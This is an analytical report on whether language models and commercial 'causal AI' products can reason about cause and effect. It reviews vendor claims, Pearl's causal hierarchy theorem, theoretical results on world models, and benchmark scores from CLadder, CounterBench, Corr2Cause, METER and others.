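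The London company causaLens sold decisionOS, software for causal reasoning. Its paper *Human-Guided Causal Discovery* explains how people and programs share the work of building a causal graph. Experts first state which groups of variables can affect which others, and can require or forbid particular arrows. Algorithms then search the data for a graph that fits these rules. A language model can suggest the direction of an arrow and give a reason. Managers, experts and data scientists then agree on the final graph.

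Experts can also specify the form of a relationship. causaLens' *Why Causal AI?* gives the example of an engineer who knows that pressure in a factory chamber rises linearly with temperature. Once the model is complete, the software can change a variable and calculate how the change affects other variables. The root-cause tool works this way, and the sample code in causaLens' *Root Cause Analysis* takes a finished causal model as input.

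The published evidence consists of win rates. causaLens (2024) reports that its discovery software beat open-source alternatives in 80% of cases on five datasets, which would be four of the five. For "what-if" estimates on 14 datasets, its models won in 93% of cases on data used to build them and in 100% on new data. The company named neither the datasets nor the competing programs, so nobody else could repeat the comparison. A program can also win while being mostly wrong, for example by getting 40% of the arrows in a graph correct when its competitor gets 30%.

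By late 2025, causaLens had changed its main product. In October, causaLens (2025) launched a "Digital Worker Factory", a platform for building AI agents that carry out whole office workflows, such as analysing clinical trials. The company said these agents had "embedded causal reasoning" and mentioned its own language model, cLAIRE, short for "Causal Logic in AI Reasoning models". The evidence in the announcement is about savings, which a program could achieve without reasoning causally. For example, a Johnson & Johnson employee said that the agents did in a day what would otherwise take a month.

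The company was still in business in 2026. In January it appointed a new board adviser, as TechIntelPro's *causaLens Appoints Ex-Avenga CEO Ludovic Gaudé as Board Advisor* (2026) reports. In May it announced a larger partnership with Syneos Health, which runs clinical trials, according to Distill Intelligence's *causaLens reduced AML false positives from 98% to 1%*.

Geminos, another vendor, gives a language model a larger role. Its Causeway software uses one to extract knowledge from text and build a causal graph, which feeds models that calculate the results of possible decisions. This description comes from an article that theCUBE Research wrote with Geminos's chief executive, Stuart Frost. The article illustrates the product with a hypothetical refinery and reports no test. A companion article from theCUBE Research, *The Role of Causality in Agentic AI*, mostly forecasts what AI agents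 will be able to do once developers add causal models to them.

### The register

The Dynatrace, New Relic and Geminos entries have no date. Anyone who wants to rely on them should look for archived copies from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Who made the claim, and when | Claim | Evidence offered | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Kıcıman and colleagues, 2023 | Beats earlier methods on cause-effect pairs and counterfactual questions | 97% on pairs, 92% on counterfactuals, 86% on actual causation | Largely: public questions, model on sale |
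| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking | Baidu, November 2025 | "causal reasoning capabilities in complex visual tasks" | General benchmark scores | Model available, but no causal result to repeat |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Alibaba Cloud, September 2025 | Can "analyze cause and effect" | Scores on mathematics and visual tests | Yes for those tests, which are not causal |
| Instana probable root cause | IBM, 2024 | Uses "causal AI" to find the source of a fault | About 90% correct in internal experiments | No |
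| Davis | Dynatrace, undated | "This is causation not correlation" | Explanation of the method | No test result to repeat |
| Causely | Causely, by December 2025 | Can "effectively and accurately infer root causes" | Explanation of the method | No test result to repeat |
| Intelligent Root Cause Analysis | New Relic, undated | Uses "advanced causal models" | Stated speed: seconds instead of hours | No test result to repeat |
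| Causeway | theCUBE Research with Geminos, undated | "AI that Knows Why" | Hypothetical example and the chief executive's account | No |
| decisionOS | causaLens, 2024 | "empowering AI systems to reason about cause and effect" | Win rates on 5 and 14 unnamed datasets | No |
| Digital Worker Factory | causaLens, October 2025 | "embedded causal reasoning" | Customers' reports of time and money saved | No |

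Only the GPT-4 entry combines a causal test with questions that outsiders could use. The other systems may still be able to reason causally, but the forecast's defenders cannot cite their announcements as demonstrations of it.

### How a claim grows

Some claims credit a system with causal reasoning on the evidence that it can find causal statements in text. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example sentence "The fracture was caused by the fall." A model extracts the causal statement by copying out "the fall" as the cause and "the fracture" as the effect. Causal knowledge would be knowing that falls break bones, whether or not a text mentions it. Causal reasoning would be working out whether a new type of hospital floor prevents fractures when the wards that have it also treat the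 frailest patients.

Anuyah and colleagues cite the need for medical AI that can reason about cause and effect, but their test of 13 open models measures careful reading. The models had to detect causal statements in a text and extract their parts. Human annotators marked a link as causal only if the text asserted it as a fact, so "Scientists believe X causes Y" did not count. The false statement "Yellow fingernails cause lung cancer" would count, and a model would be correct if it extracted yellow fingernails as the cause and lung cancer as the effect.

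Confusing the two abilities can also make a system look worse than it is. The best scores were 49.6% for detection and 47.1% for extraction, and the best detector scored only 2.5% on extraction. Those are poor results for tools that read medical records, but they don't show whether the same models could answer a causal question when given all the facts.

"Pairwise causal discovery" can mean inferring a causal direction from two columns of numbers, as the older methods did, choosing a direction from two variable names, as GPT-4 did, or finding a cause and its effect in a sentence. So a reader who sees only the name and the score can't tell which ability the researchers measured.

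The term "causal reasoning" is used just as loosely. theCUBE Research uses it for simulating "what-if" scenarios, so a program that recalculates a customer's own model with a new price would qualify. The Geminos product uses a language model to extract statements, turns them into a graph, and uses the graph to give advice on decisions. Frost calls language models "just big correlational engines" that don't understand causal effects, yet his product uses one to draft the causal graph. If a maintenance report wrongly lists a pump fault as the cause of a leak, the model may copy the mistake into the graph. Every calculation that depends on that link will then be wrong, unless an expert notices the mistake.

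## Deciding whether training on text rules the claim out

Some critics argue that a language model trained only on text cannot reason causally, so there is no need to test it. If they are right, GPT-4's scores must have another explanation, and no such model could have made the forecast true.

The argument is that a language model learns only associations, because training teaches it which words tend to follow which. Associations do not determine what an intervention would do, so on this view the model can answer questions about interventions only by luck. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote an early version from Pearl. He wrote that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, "however noble or sophisticated" that property is.

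The step from associations to interventions rests on a theorem. The weak point is the assumption that text contains only associations.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost any structural causal model, the facts at one of Pearl's levels do not fix the facts at the levels above. To answer a question at a given level, a reasoner needs knowledge from that level or a higher one. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from associations to interventions has none, because for every model there is another that produces the same observed data but a different effect for some intervention.

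One of their examples needs only two variables. X is 1 if a patient received a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovered. Two hidden background factors, U₁ and U₂, are fair coin flips, so there are four equally common kinds of patient. In Model A, treatment and recovery have nothing to do with each other:

X ← U₁

Y ← U₂

In Model B, both background factors affect treatment and recovery:

X ← 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0

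Y ← 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1; otherwise 0

| U₁, U₂ | Model A: observed X, Y | Model B: observed X, Y | Model A: Y under do(X = 1) | Model B: Y under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs in a quarter of patients, so a hospital would see half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover. If everyone received the treatment, the recovery rate, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), would be 1/2 in Model A and 3/4 in Model B. If nobody received it, half would recover in either model. The treatment is therefore useless in Model A but would raise the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in Model B. Hospital records don't show this benefit in Model B because the patients who need the treatment to recover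 (U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1) never get it.

Neither more records nor a larger program would tell the two models apart, because they make the same predictions about every pattern the records could contain. A randomised trial would, and so would an assumption. If the hospital knows that nothing affecting recovery influenced the choice of treatment, it can reject Model B. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general, since much of the field consists of combining data with assumptions of this kind.

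*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by measuring how much information the answers at each level contain. It finds that, in the worst cases, learning to predict observations need not make a system competent with interventions, which is a weaker claim than saying it never can.

The theorem assumes a finite set of variables with no causal loops. It also assumes that the reasoner knows only lower-level facts about those variables, which is not true of a reasoner trained on text.

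### Why text is a different kind of data

A language model learns from text rather than from a table of X and Y, and that text may include the sentence "In a randomised trial, 75% of treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the others." The model is trained to predict these words, but they report the result of an intervention. The theorem implies that patterns among words cannot settle what would happen if somebody changed the words, but it does not rule out that those patterns carry information about what would happen to patients.

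*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. It defines a "meta" structural causal model as one whose observed data include answers to interventional questions about another model. Its example uses chocolate and Nobel prizes. Suppose that half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if a second coin lands heads. Other countries do neither. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-eating countries do. Someone with only these figures might recommend chocolate. Someone who has also read that chocolate does not affect prizes can conclude that making every country eat a lot of it would leave the share of prize-winning countries at a quarter. The written statement is also observed data, but it supplies the causal graph that the figures lack.

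Pearl accepted the point soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), he said he had to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information. He said the restrictions between the levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text". According to a summary of another interview, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he thinks language models can learn from the causal models in what people write.

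Pearl did not conclude that these systems understand causes. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT first remarked that shooting people is dangerous. After several more prompts, it correctly explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl said that ChatGPT still had no causal model of its own, and that it would need prompting again from scratch to answer a question about inoculations with the same structure. Anyone can test that prediction on a newer model by changing the story and keeping the structure.

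People still quote Pearl's earlier verdicts. In November 2026, *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his remark that deep learning had produced machines with "no intelligence". When a source cites Pearl as proof that language models cannot answer causal questions, readers can check whether the quoted statement predates 2023.

### The causal parrots argument

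Even if text contains causal information, a model might only repeat it. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature, one of the pairs that GPT-4 judged by name. A language model can pick up the answer from Wikipedia, where somebody has already stated it. It learns a correlation between sentences about causes, for instance that a question about altitude and temperature goes with the answer "yes". This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since people write false causal statements too.

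Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training data and giving that answer reduces its training error. They have not proved it. A proof would have to trace the causal facts in the training data to their origins and show that they are the best answers by the standard used in training. The researchers consider both steps infeasible or "fiendishly difficult" to check.

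Researchers have tested how models answer causal questions, with mixed results. One set of 20 questions used chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 scored 45%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but the researchers suspected that its training data included the questions, which they had already published. In another set, they replaced the letters with words, including invented ones such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things. It could not have read beforehand what a Quab causes, so it must have used the premises in the question. Six easy questions are little evidence, but they count against the idea that models can only recite causal facts.

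A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had seen many chains of this form and copied the pattern, which may well be true. But a student who applies the adjustment formula learned from a textbook to a new hospital's figures is also following a learned pattern, and still derives a causal conclusion that the textbook did not contain. If the conjecture covers general rules as well as particular facts, it is compatible with the weak reading of the forecast. It counts against the forecast only if models fail when the answer is not in their training text, which experiments on memorisation would have to test.

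### Learning to experiment by reading

Text also contains accounts of how people found causes, such as scientific papers and descriptions of how a programmer found a bug. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from such accounts without doing any experiments during training.

The simulated environment had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and used the results to choose the intervention that would raise a particular variable as far as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions. In every training graph, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the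 expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a game in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object won. The model was not told which property mattered, but it could alter objects to find out. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the deciding property was always one of the same two, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

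These results do not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the learner collects interventional data when it is tested. The formal argument assumes that the training records show an expert whose experiments reveal the whole graph, and that the learner can carry out the same kind of experiment. Testing is needed to find out whether the learner will apply the strategy correctly to a new graph. The simulated graphs were small and had no loops, the choice of actions was limited, and the researchers selected the examples for Chinchilla's prompt by how well they worked on similar tasks. The study shows that learning from text does not rule out the strong reading, but it does not show that a commercial agent could investigate a real disease. It offers less support for the claim when applied to a chatbot that cannot run experiments.

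Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training itself resembles experimentation. By comparing enormous numbers of passages from different contexts, a model can identify which words make a difference to what follows, much as a scientist does by varying one circumstance at a time. But a scientist decides what to vary, whereas two passages that differ in one important word usually differ in other ways, so the comparison can be confounded.

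Many commercial models learn from more than text. Developers commonly train them further by rewarding good responses, which gives the models data about the results of their own actions. Pearl told Mackenzie that this training, called reinforcement learning, reaches "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program trained this way learns how well its past moves worked, but cannot infer anything about a move it has never tried.

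### What a capable agent must have learned

The opposite argument is that a system that copes well enough with change must have learned how causes work in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

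The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions by finding the point at which a change of circumstances makes the agent switch from one decision to another. Models A and B can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient will recover. It knows that with probability q something will prevent recovery, and that otherwise the patient will get the treatment. The chance of recovery is

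(1 − q) × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

A good predictor will answer "yes" as long as this probability is above one half. In Model B, it switches to "no" when q passes 1/3, because 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. In Model A, it switches at any q above zero. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can calculate the effect of the treatment, so the agent's behaviour must contain that information.

The theorem requires good decisions under every "local" change to the environment and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change sets or shifts any variable, including a hidden one. The best decision must depend on the environment but must not affect it. A diagnosis meets these conditions, but a choice of treatment does not, because treatment affects the patient. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best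 possible, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links.

This theorem supports a claim about a product only if tests under interventions show that the product copes with all these changes. The theorem also gives sceptics an argument, because no agent can learn to adapt so widely from training data that do not contain enough information to identify the causal model. The hospital records from Models A and B alone would not be enough.

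Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes what it does. For example, a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer reveals by its choice which plan is more likely to succeed. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

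√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.75 for two-step goals, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.07 for 101-step goals. The researchers also prove that agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model.

Such a model contains some causal information, because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. But it need not include whether one feature of the environment causes another at the same moment. An agent might know how every button on a machine changes pressure and temperature without knowing which of the two affects the other. If an engineer fixed the pressure by hand, the agent might be unable to predict the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

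Their proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, and that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. The agent might not use it to plan, and a language model might not be able to use it to answer causal questions.

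*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". That is true of agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but a product does not meet them just because its maker calls it a general-purpose agent.

### What theory leaves to tests

Even in theory, no program can work out the effects of interventions from observed records without an experiment or some knowledge of how the records arose. This limit applies to causal AI products as much as to language models, so a buyer should ask what assumptions the software adds to the data.

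A tester can turn the same result into a question by giving a system the hospital records from Models A and B, with invented names for the disease and the treatment, and asking whether the treatment works. The correct answer is that the records are not enough to tell. A system that confidently answers "no effect" has confused association with intervention.

A language model can still apply a learned rule to assumptions stated in the question, which is enough for the weak reading of the forecast. For the middle reading, it can use background knowledge from text to decide which assumptions suit unfamiliar data. An agent with suitable tools can run experiments, as the strong reading requires. Tests are needed to establish how reliably the systems on sale in 2025 did any of this.

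## Testing with written causal questions

A simple way to test a language model is to ask it a written causal question and compare its answer with the known one. Researchers can ask thousands of such questions, and outsiders can repeat the test if they have the same questions and model. But published scores for models available in 2025 range from about 30% to over 90%. The tests use different tasks, and some have better answer keys than others.

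### Calculating from stated premises

CLadder, which a group led by Zhijing Jin released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. A program generates each question by randomly picking a causal graph, a question type and a set of probabilities, calculating the correct answer (always yes or no), and using templates to put the problem into English. The main set has 10,112 questions: 3,160 about associations, 3,160 about interventions and 3,792 about counterfactuals. Some contradict common sense, such as by stating that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs. Others use invented words, such as "zory affects gwet", so that a model cannot rely on general knowledge.

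*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) gives an example about university admissions. Talent and effort both directly affect whether an elite institution admits a student, and among admitted students, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66. The models had to say whether talent affects hard work. The correct answer is "no", because the causal graph has arrows from talent and effort to admission but none between talent and effort. Admission is therefore a collider. Admitted students with less talent have usually worked harder, which is enough to produce the negative correlation. One of the two models Vamosi tested at first said "yes" because the correlation was so strong.

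Other questions need arithmetic. Here is an invented one in the same style. Zory directly affects gwet and blim, and gwet directly affects blim. Gwet occurs in 30% of cases without zory and 80% of cases with it. The chance of blim is:

| | Without gwet | With gwet |
|---|---|---|
| Without zory | 20% | 70% |
| With zory | 10% | 60% |

If we disregard the effect that runs through gwet, does zory make blim more likely? The overall chances of blim are

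without zory: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35

with zory: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

So zory makes blim more likely overall. To remove the effect through gwet, we have to imagine adding zory while leaving gwet as common as it would have been without zory:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

That is lower than 0.35, so the answer is "no". A model that compared only the overall chances would get it wrong. The question is counterfactual because it combines the presence of zory with the level gwet would have had without it.

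Scores on CLadder have risen a great deal since 2023:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 with a causal prompt | March 2023 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | December 2025 | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | December 2025 | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | April 2026 | 94.7% |

The causal prompt instructed GPT-4 to write down the graph, identify the type of question and collect the numbers before calculating. Most of the gain came from questions about association, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 83.4%. On counterfactual questions, it rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%. For comparison, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on 100 questions.

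The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scores come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), which used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-4 scored 71.0% on these, nine points more than in 2023, so the improvement since then is probably smaller than the table suggests. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the old and new questions, so GPT-4's higher score may come from the prompt or the version of the model rather than from easier questions. Clarke and colleagues also found patterns in CLadder that let a program score well without reasoning causally, so even a score of 94.7% doesn't establish causal reasoning without a separate check.

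An average score can also hide a weakness. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 99.6% on questions about the average effect of an intervention and 88.9% on one kind of counterfactual. It scored 58.6% on collider questions like the one about admissions, although CLadder places these at association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on the collider questions.

There is less evidence about the start of 2025. Vamosi cites an earlier trial in which OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading public models, scored 89% on 100 questions. With so few questions, the figure could easily be six points too high or too low, and Vamosi says the sample may have contained mostly easy ones.

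Vamosi also had Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 criticise each other's answers. The debate raised Qwen3's score from 84.2% to 89.4%, and its score on counterfactuals from 71.5% to 80.4%. Both models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a user could not have identified the errors by asking how sure the model was. The prompt had told them to be confident, which may have made this worse.

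*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 causal questions that require no arithmetic. Each describes between five and nine events with invented names. In the simplest type, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on until the last event causes Y, and the question is whether Y would occur if X did not. The answer is "no", provided that nothing else can set off the chain. Harder types change two events at once, add a second assumption to the first, include an observed fact or add a confounder. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions.

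When Chen and colleagues asked the questions without special instructions, most models did no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%. Some models gave the same answer to every question of a given type. The researchers then wrote a prompt with worked examples and instructions to infer the background conditions, apply the change, trace its consequences and check the result. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%.

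Newer models did not do better without such help. Clarke and colleagues gave them a "one-word prompt", presumably one that requires only a yes or no. GPT-5.2 scored 50.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test. It would be odd, though, if GPT-5.5 could not trace a chain of events that GPT-4o could trace with instructions. The wording may be part of the problem, because "X causes Y" does not strictly mean that Y never happens without X. A model that took the sentence literally might give the same answer every time, which would score exactly 50%, but accuracy alone can't show whether that happened.

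### Inferring causes from stated correlations

Questions in CLadder and CounterBench describe the causal graph, but in Corr2Cause the model has to infer it. Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). They generated 6,325 causal graphs with two to six variables and worked out which variables would be correlated in each. Each question lists the correlations from one graph and makes a causal statement, which the model has to judge as valid or invalid. The questions use letters for the variables and state that no hidden variables exist.

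In the answer key, a statement is valid only if it is true in every causal graph that fits the correlations. Suppose A and B are both correlated with C, but not with each other. Only one graph fits, with arrows from A to C and from B to C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three are correlated, but the correlation between A and C disappears when B is held fixed. Three graphs fit: A causes B and B causes C; C causes B and B causes A; or B causes both A and C. "A directly causes B" is true in only the first, so it is invalid.

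About 15% of the statements in the test set are valid. A program that called everything invalid would therefore be right 84.8% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4, which was right 64.6% of the time in 2023. For this reason Jin and colleagues mainly report a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's "valid" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of valid statements it finds. GPT-4 had 20.9% precision and 47.7% recall, for an F1 of 29.1. Random guessing scores 20.4, and calling every statement valid scores 26.4. Smaller models trained on examples from the test reached an F1 of up to 94.7, but the best of them fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the statements.

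Reasoning models did much better without such training. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025. They prompted the models to use the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. Like the methods described earlier, the algorithm drops any link that vanishes when other variables are held fixed. It then looks for colliders and works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can.

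| System | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 93.3% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 95.3% |

The four-prompt version gave each step its own prompt and used ordinary code to pass the results along. With this help, o3-mini found the links almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes near the end, when deciding whether the statement held in every remaining graph.

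These scores are good evidence that models available in 2025 could follow a causal method through many steps. But the researchers chose the method, so the scores do not show whether a model would have picked a suitable one itself. They are also weak evidence about causal AI products, because a conventional program can run the PC algorithm on such questions without mistakes.

### Reading a passage and imagining alternatives

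Most causal questions people ask don't come with a list of correlations. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about 4,145 short passages. Each passage has three questions, so differences between passages cannot explain why a model does better on one type of question than another.

One passage describes a patient with a blocked heart artery. The first question is what caused the lack of blood flow to the heart, and the answer in the passage is the blockage. The second is what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to reopen the artery, and according to the passage, this would restore blood flow. The last is whether less heart muscle would have died if doctors had found the blockage at the initial screening. Less would have died, because the damage built up during four hours without treatment.

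The passages and their cause-effect pairs came from four existing collections. Li and colleagues asked three advanced models about each pair without showing them the passage, and kept the pair only if none of the models identified a causal link. This makes the questions hard to answer from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, the answers for interventions and counterfactuals, and the wrong options. The wrong options included facts from the passage that were true but irrelevant, and statements that swapped cause and effect. People then edited or discarded the drafts.

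With five options, random guessing would score 20%. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored:

| Model | Cause in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%. All three models were available by the end of 2025.

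METER's first type of question, which it labels "causal discovery", mostly measures reading comprehension, because the passage states or implies the cause. The other two types are closer to causal reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, models failed on the first type mainly because irrelevant details distracted them, and on the other two mainly because their answers strayed from the passage.

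The low counterfactual scores may be partly due to the answer key. A passage reports what happened to a patient, but rarely contains enough information to establish what would have happened otherwise. The key then gives the answer that a language model and several editors judged most plausible, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable. CLadder does not have this problem because its program calculates each answer from the full causal model.

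The difficulty is greater when a question comes without a passage. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 broad questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Such questions have no single right answer, so OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the explanations in two ways. It broke each response into causal steps and checked whether its text supported each one. It also marked the response against a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two grades.

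GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the only one that customers could have used in 2025, scored 52.3. The check on causal steps measures whether a response clearly supports its own claims, and Wang and colleagues caution that it is not a full judgement of whether those claims are true. A false but well-explained story could therefore do well on this part, and Qwen3-Max's score doesn't mean that about half of what it wrote was wrong. The grader came from the same company as GPT-5.5, which may have helped that model. The test is useful for finding gaps in an explanation, but it doesn't set a pass mark for judging the forecast.

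### Recalling research findings

In October 2025, Lee, Park and colleagues reported much worse results in *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships*. Their test has 29,972 questions based on economics and finance research. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did best with 60.6%, while GPT-5 scored 30.4% and GPT-5-mini scored 38.6%. The way the researchers made the questions suggests that these scores don't prove the leading models of 2025 were poor at causal reasoning.

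They collected 14,977 papers from eight leading journals and had GPT-5-mini extract causal claims from the titles and abstracts. Each claim names a cause, an effect and a direction: increase, decrease or none. GPT-5-mini processed every paper five times, and the researchers kept a claim if it appeared at least four times, which left 11,869. They turned these into four types of question:

- Is this claim true?
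- Given that a cause has one effect, is a claim about another of its effects true?
- Given that an effect has one cause, is a claim about another of its causes true?
- Does this cause increase the effect, decrease it or leave it unchanged?

Finally, they removed any question that three small models had all answered correctly.

Two people checked 104 of the extracted claims, and 94% received at least seven of eight points, although the checkers' agreement statistic was only moderate, at 0.57. The answer key is therefore probably a fair record of what the abstracts say. It is less certain that each claim is a proven causal fact. Lee and colleagues describe the relationships as scientifically validated, but GPT-5-mini was given only titles and abstracts. One sample question concerns contracts in which a second offer cannot depend on an earlier choice. That sounds like a result from a mathematical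 model, which may be correct under the model's assumptions even if no one has measured the effect.

The balance of answers is a more serious problem. "True" is the correct answer to all 10,012 questions of the first type and to most questions of the next two. In the last type, "increase" is correct 6,151 times out of 9,400. A program that always answered "true" or "increase" would therefore score

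(17,795 + 6,151) / 29,972 = 79.9%,

about 19 points more than the best model, without reading the questions. A low score may show mainly that a model was reluctant to say "true".

The models had a reason for that reluctance, since they were instructed to use only the information provided, not external knowledge. But the first type of question provides only the claim, and the others add little. One gives the premise that subsidised child care in Quebec increased hostile parenting, followed by the claim that it decreased parents' health. The premise doesn't show whether the claim is true, so a model has to know the study or guess. A model that followed the prompt carefully might well refuse to call the claim true, and its answer would be marked wrong.

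Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by giving GPT-5-mini a tenth of the questions without the instruction. Its score rose from 38.6% to 54.3% overall, and from 25.9% to 58.7% on the first type of question. They did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5, but the same instruction probably lowered its score too. The answer key can serve as a record of published claims, but the test as a whole is poor evidence for or against causal reasoning.

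### Why the scores disagree

The earlier kidney-stone example can illustrate three different tasks. The model has to calculate when a question gives the success rates for each stone size and asks which operation would work better if every patient had it. It has to read carefully when a passage says that doctors used open surgery for the harder cases and the question asks why that operation's overall success rate was lower. It has to remember the study when the question names only the two operations and asks which works better. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so GPT-5's 93.0% for finding causes in METER's passages is compatible with its 30.4% on the economics questions.

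The help models received also varied. GPT-4o's score on CounterBench rose by almost 37 points when the prompt explained how to proceed, and reasoning added 15 points to GPT-5.2's score on CLadder. A fair description of a product's abilities should specify the prompt and settings as well as the model.

For each test, the table shows a strong result from a model available by the end of 2025 and which interpretation of the forecast that result applies to.

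| Test | Task | Result | Published | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Calculate from a graph and probabilities | 91.7% (GPT-5.2 with reasoning) | 2026 | Weak |
| CounterBench | Trace a change through a chain of events | 91.8% (DeepSeek-V3 with detailed instructions) | 2025 | Weak |
| Corr2Cause | Infer causes from listed correlations | F1 of 83.8 (o3-mini with four prompts) | 2025 | Weak |
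| METER | Work out consequences from a passage | 81.9% on interventions, 73.1% on counterfactuals (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2026 | Weak |
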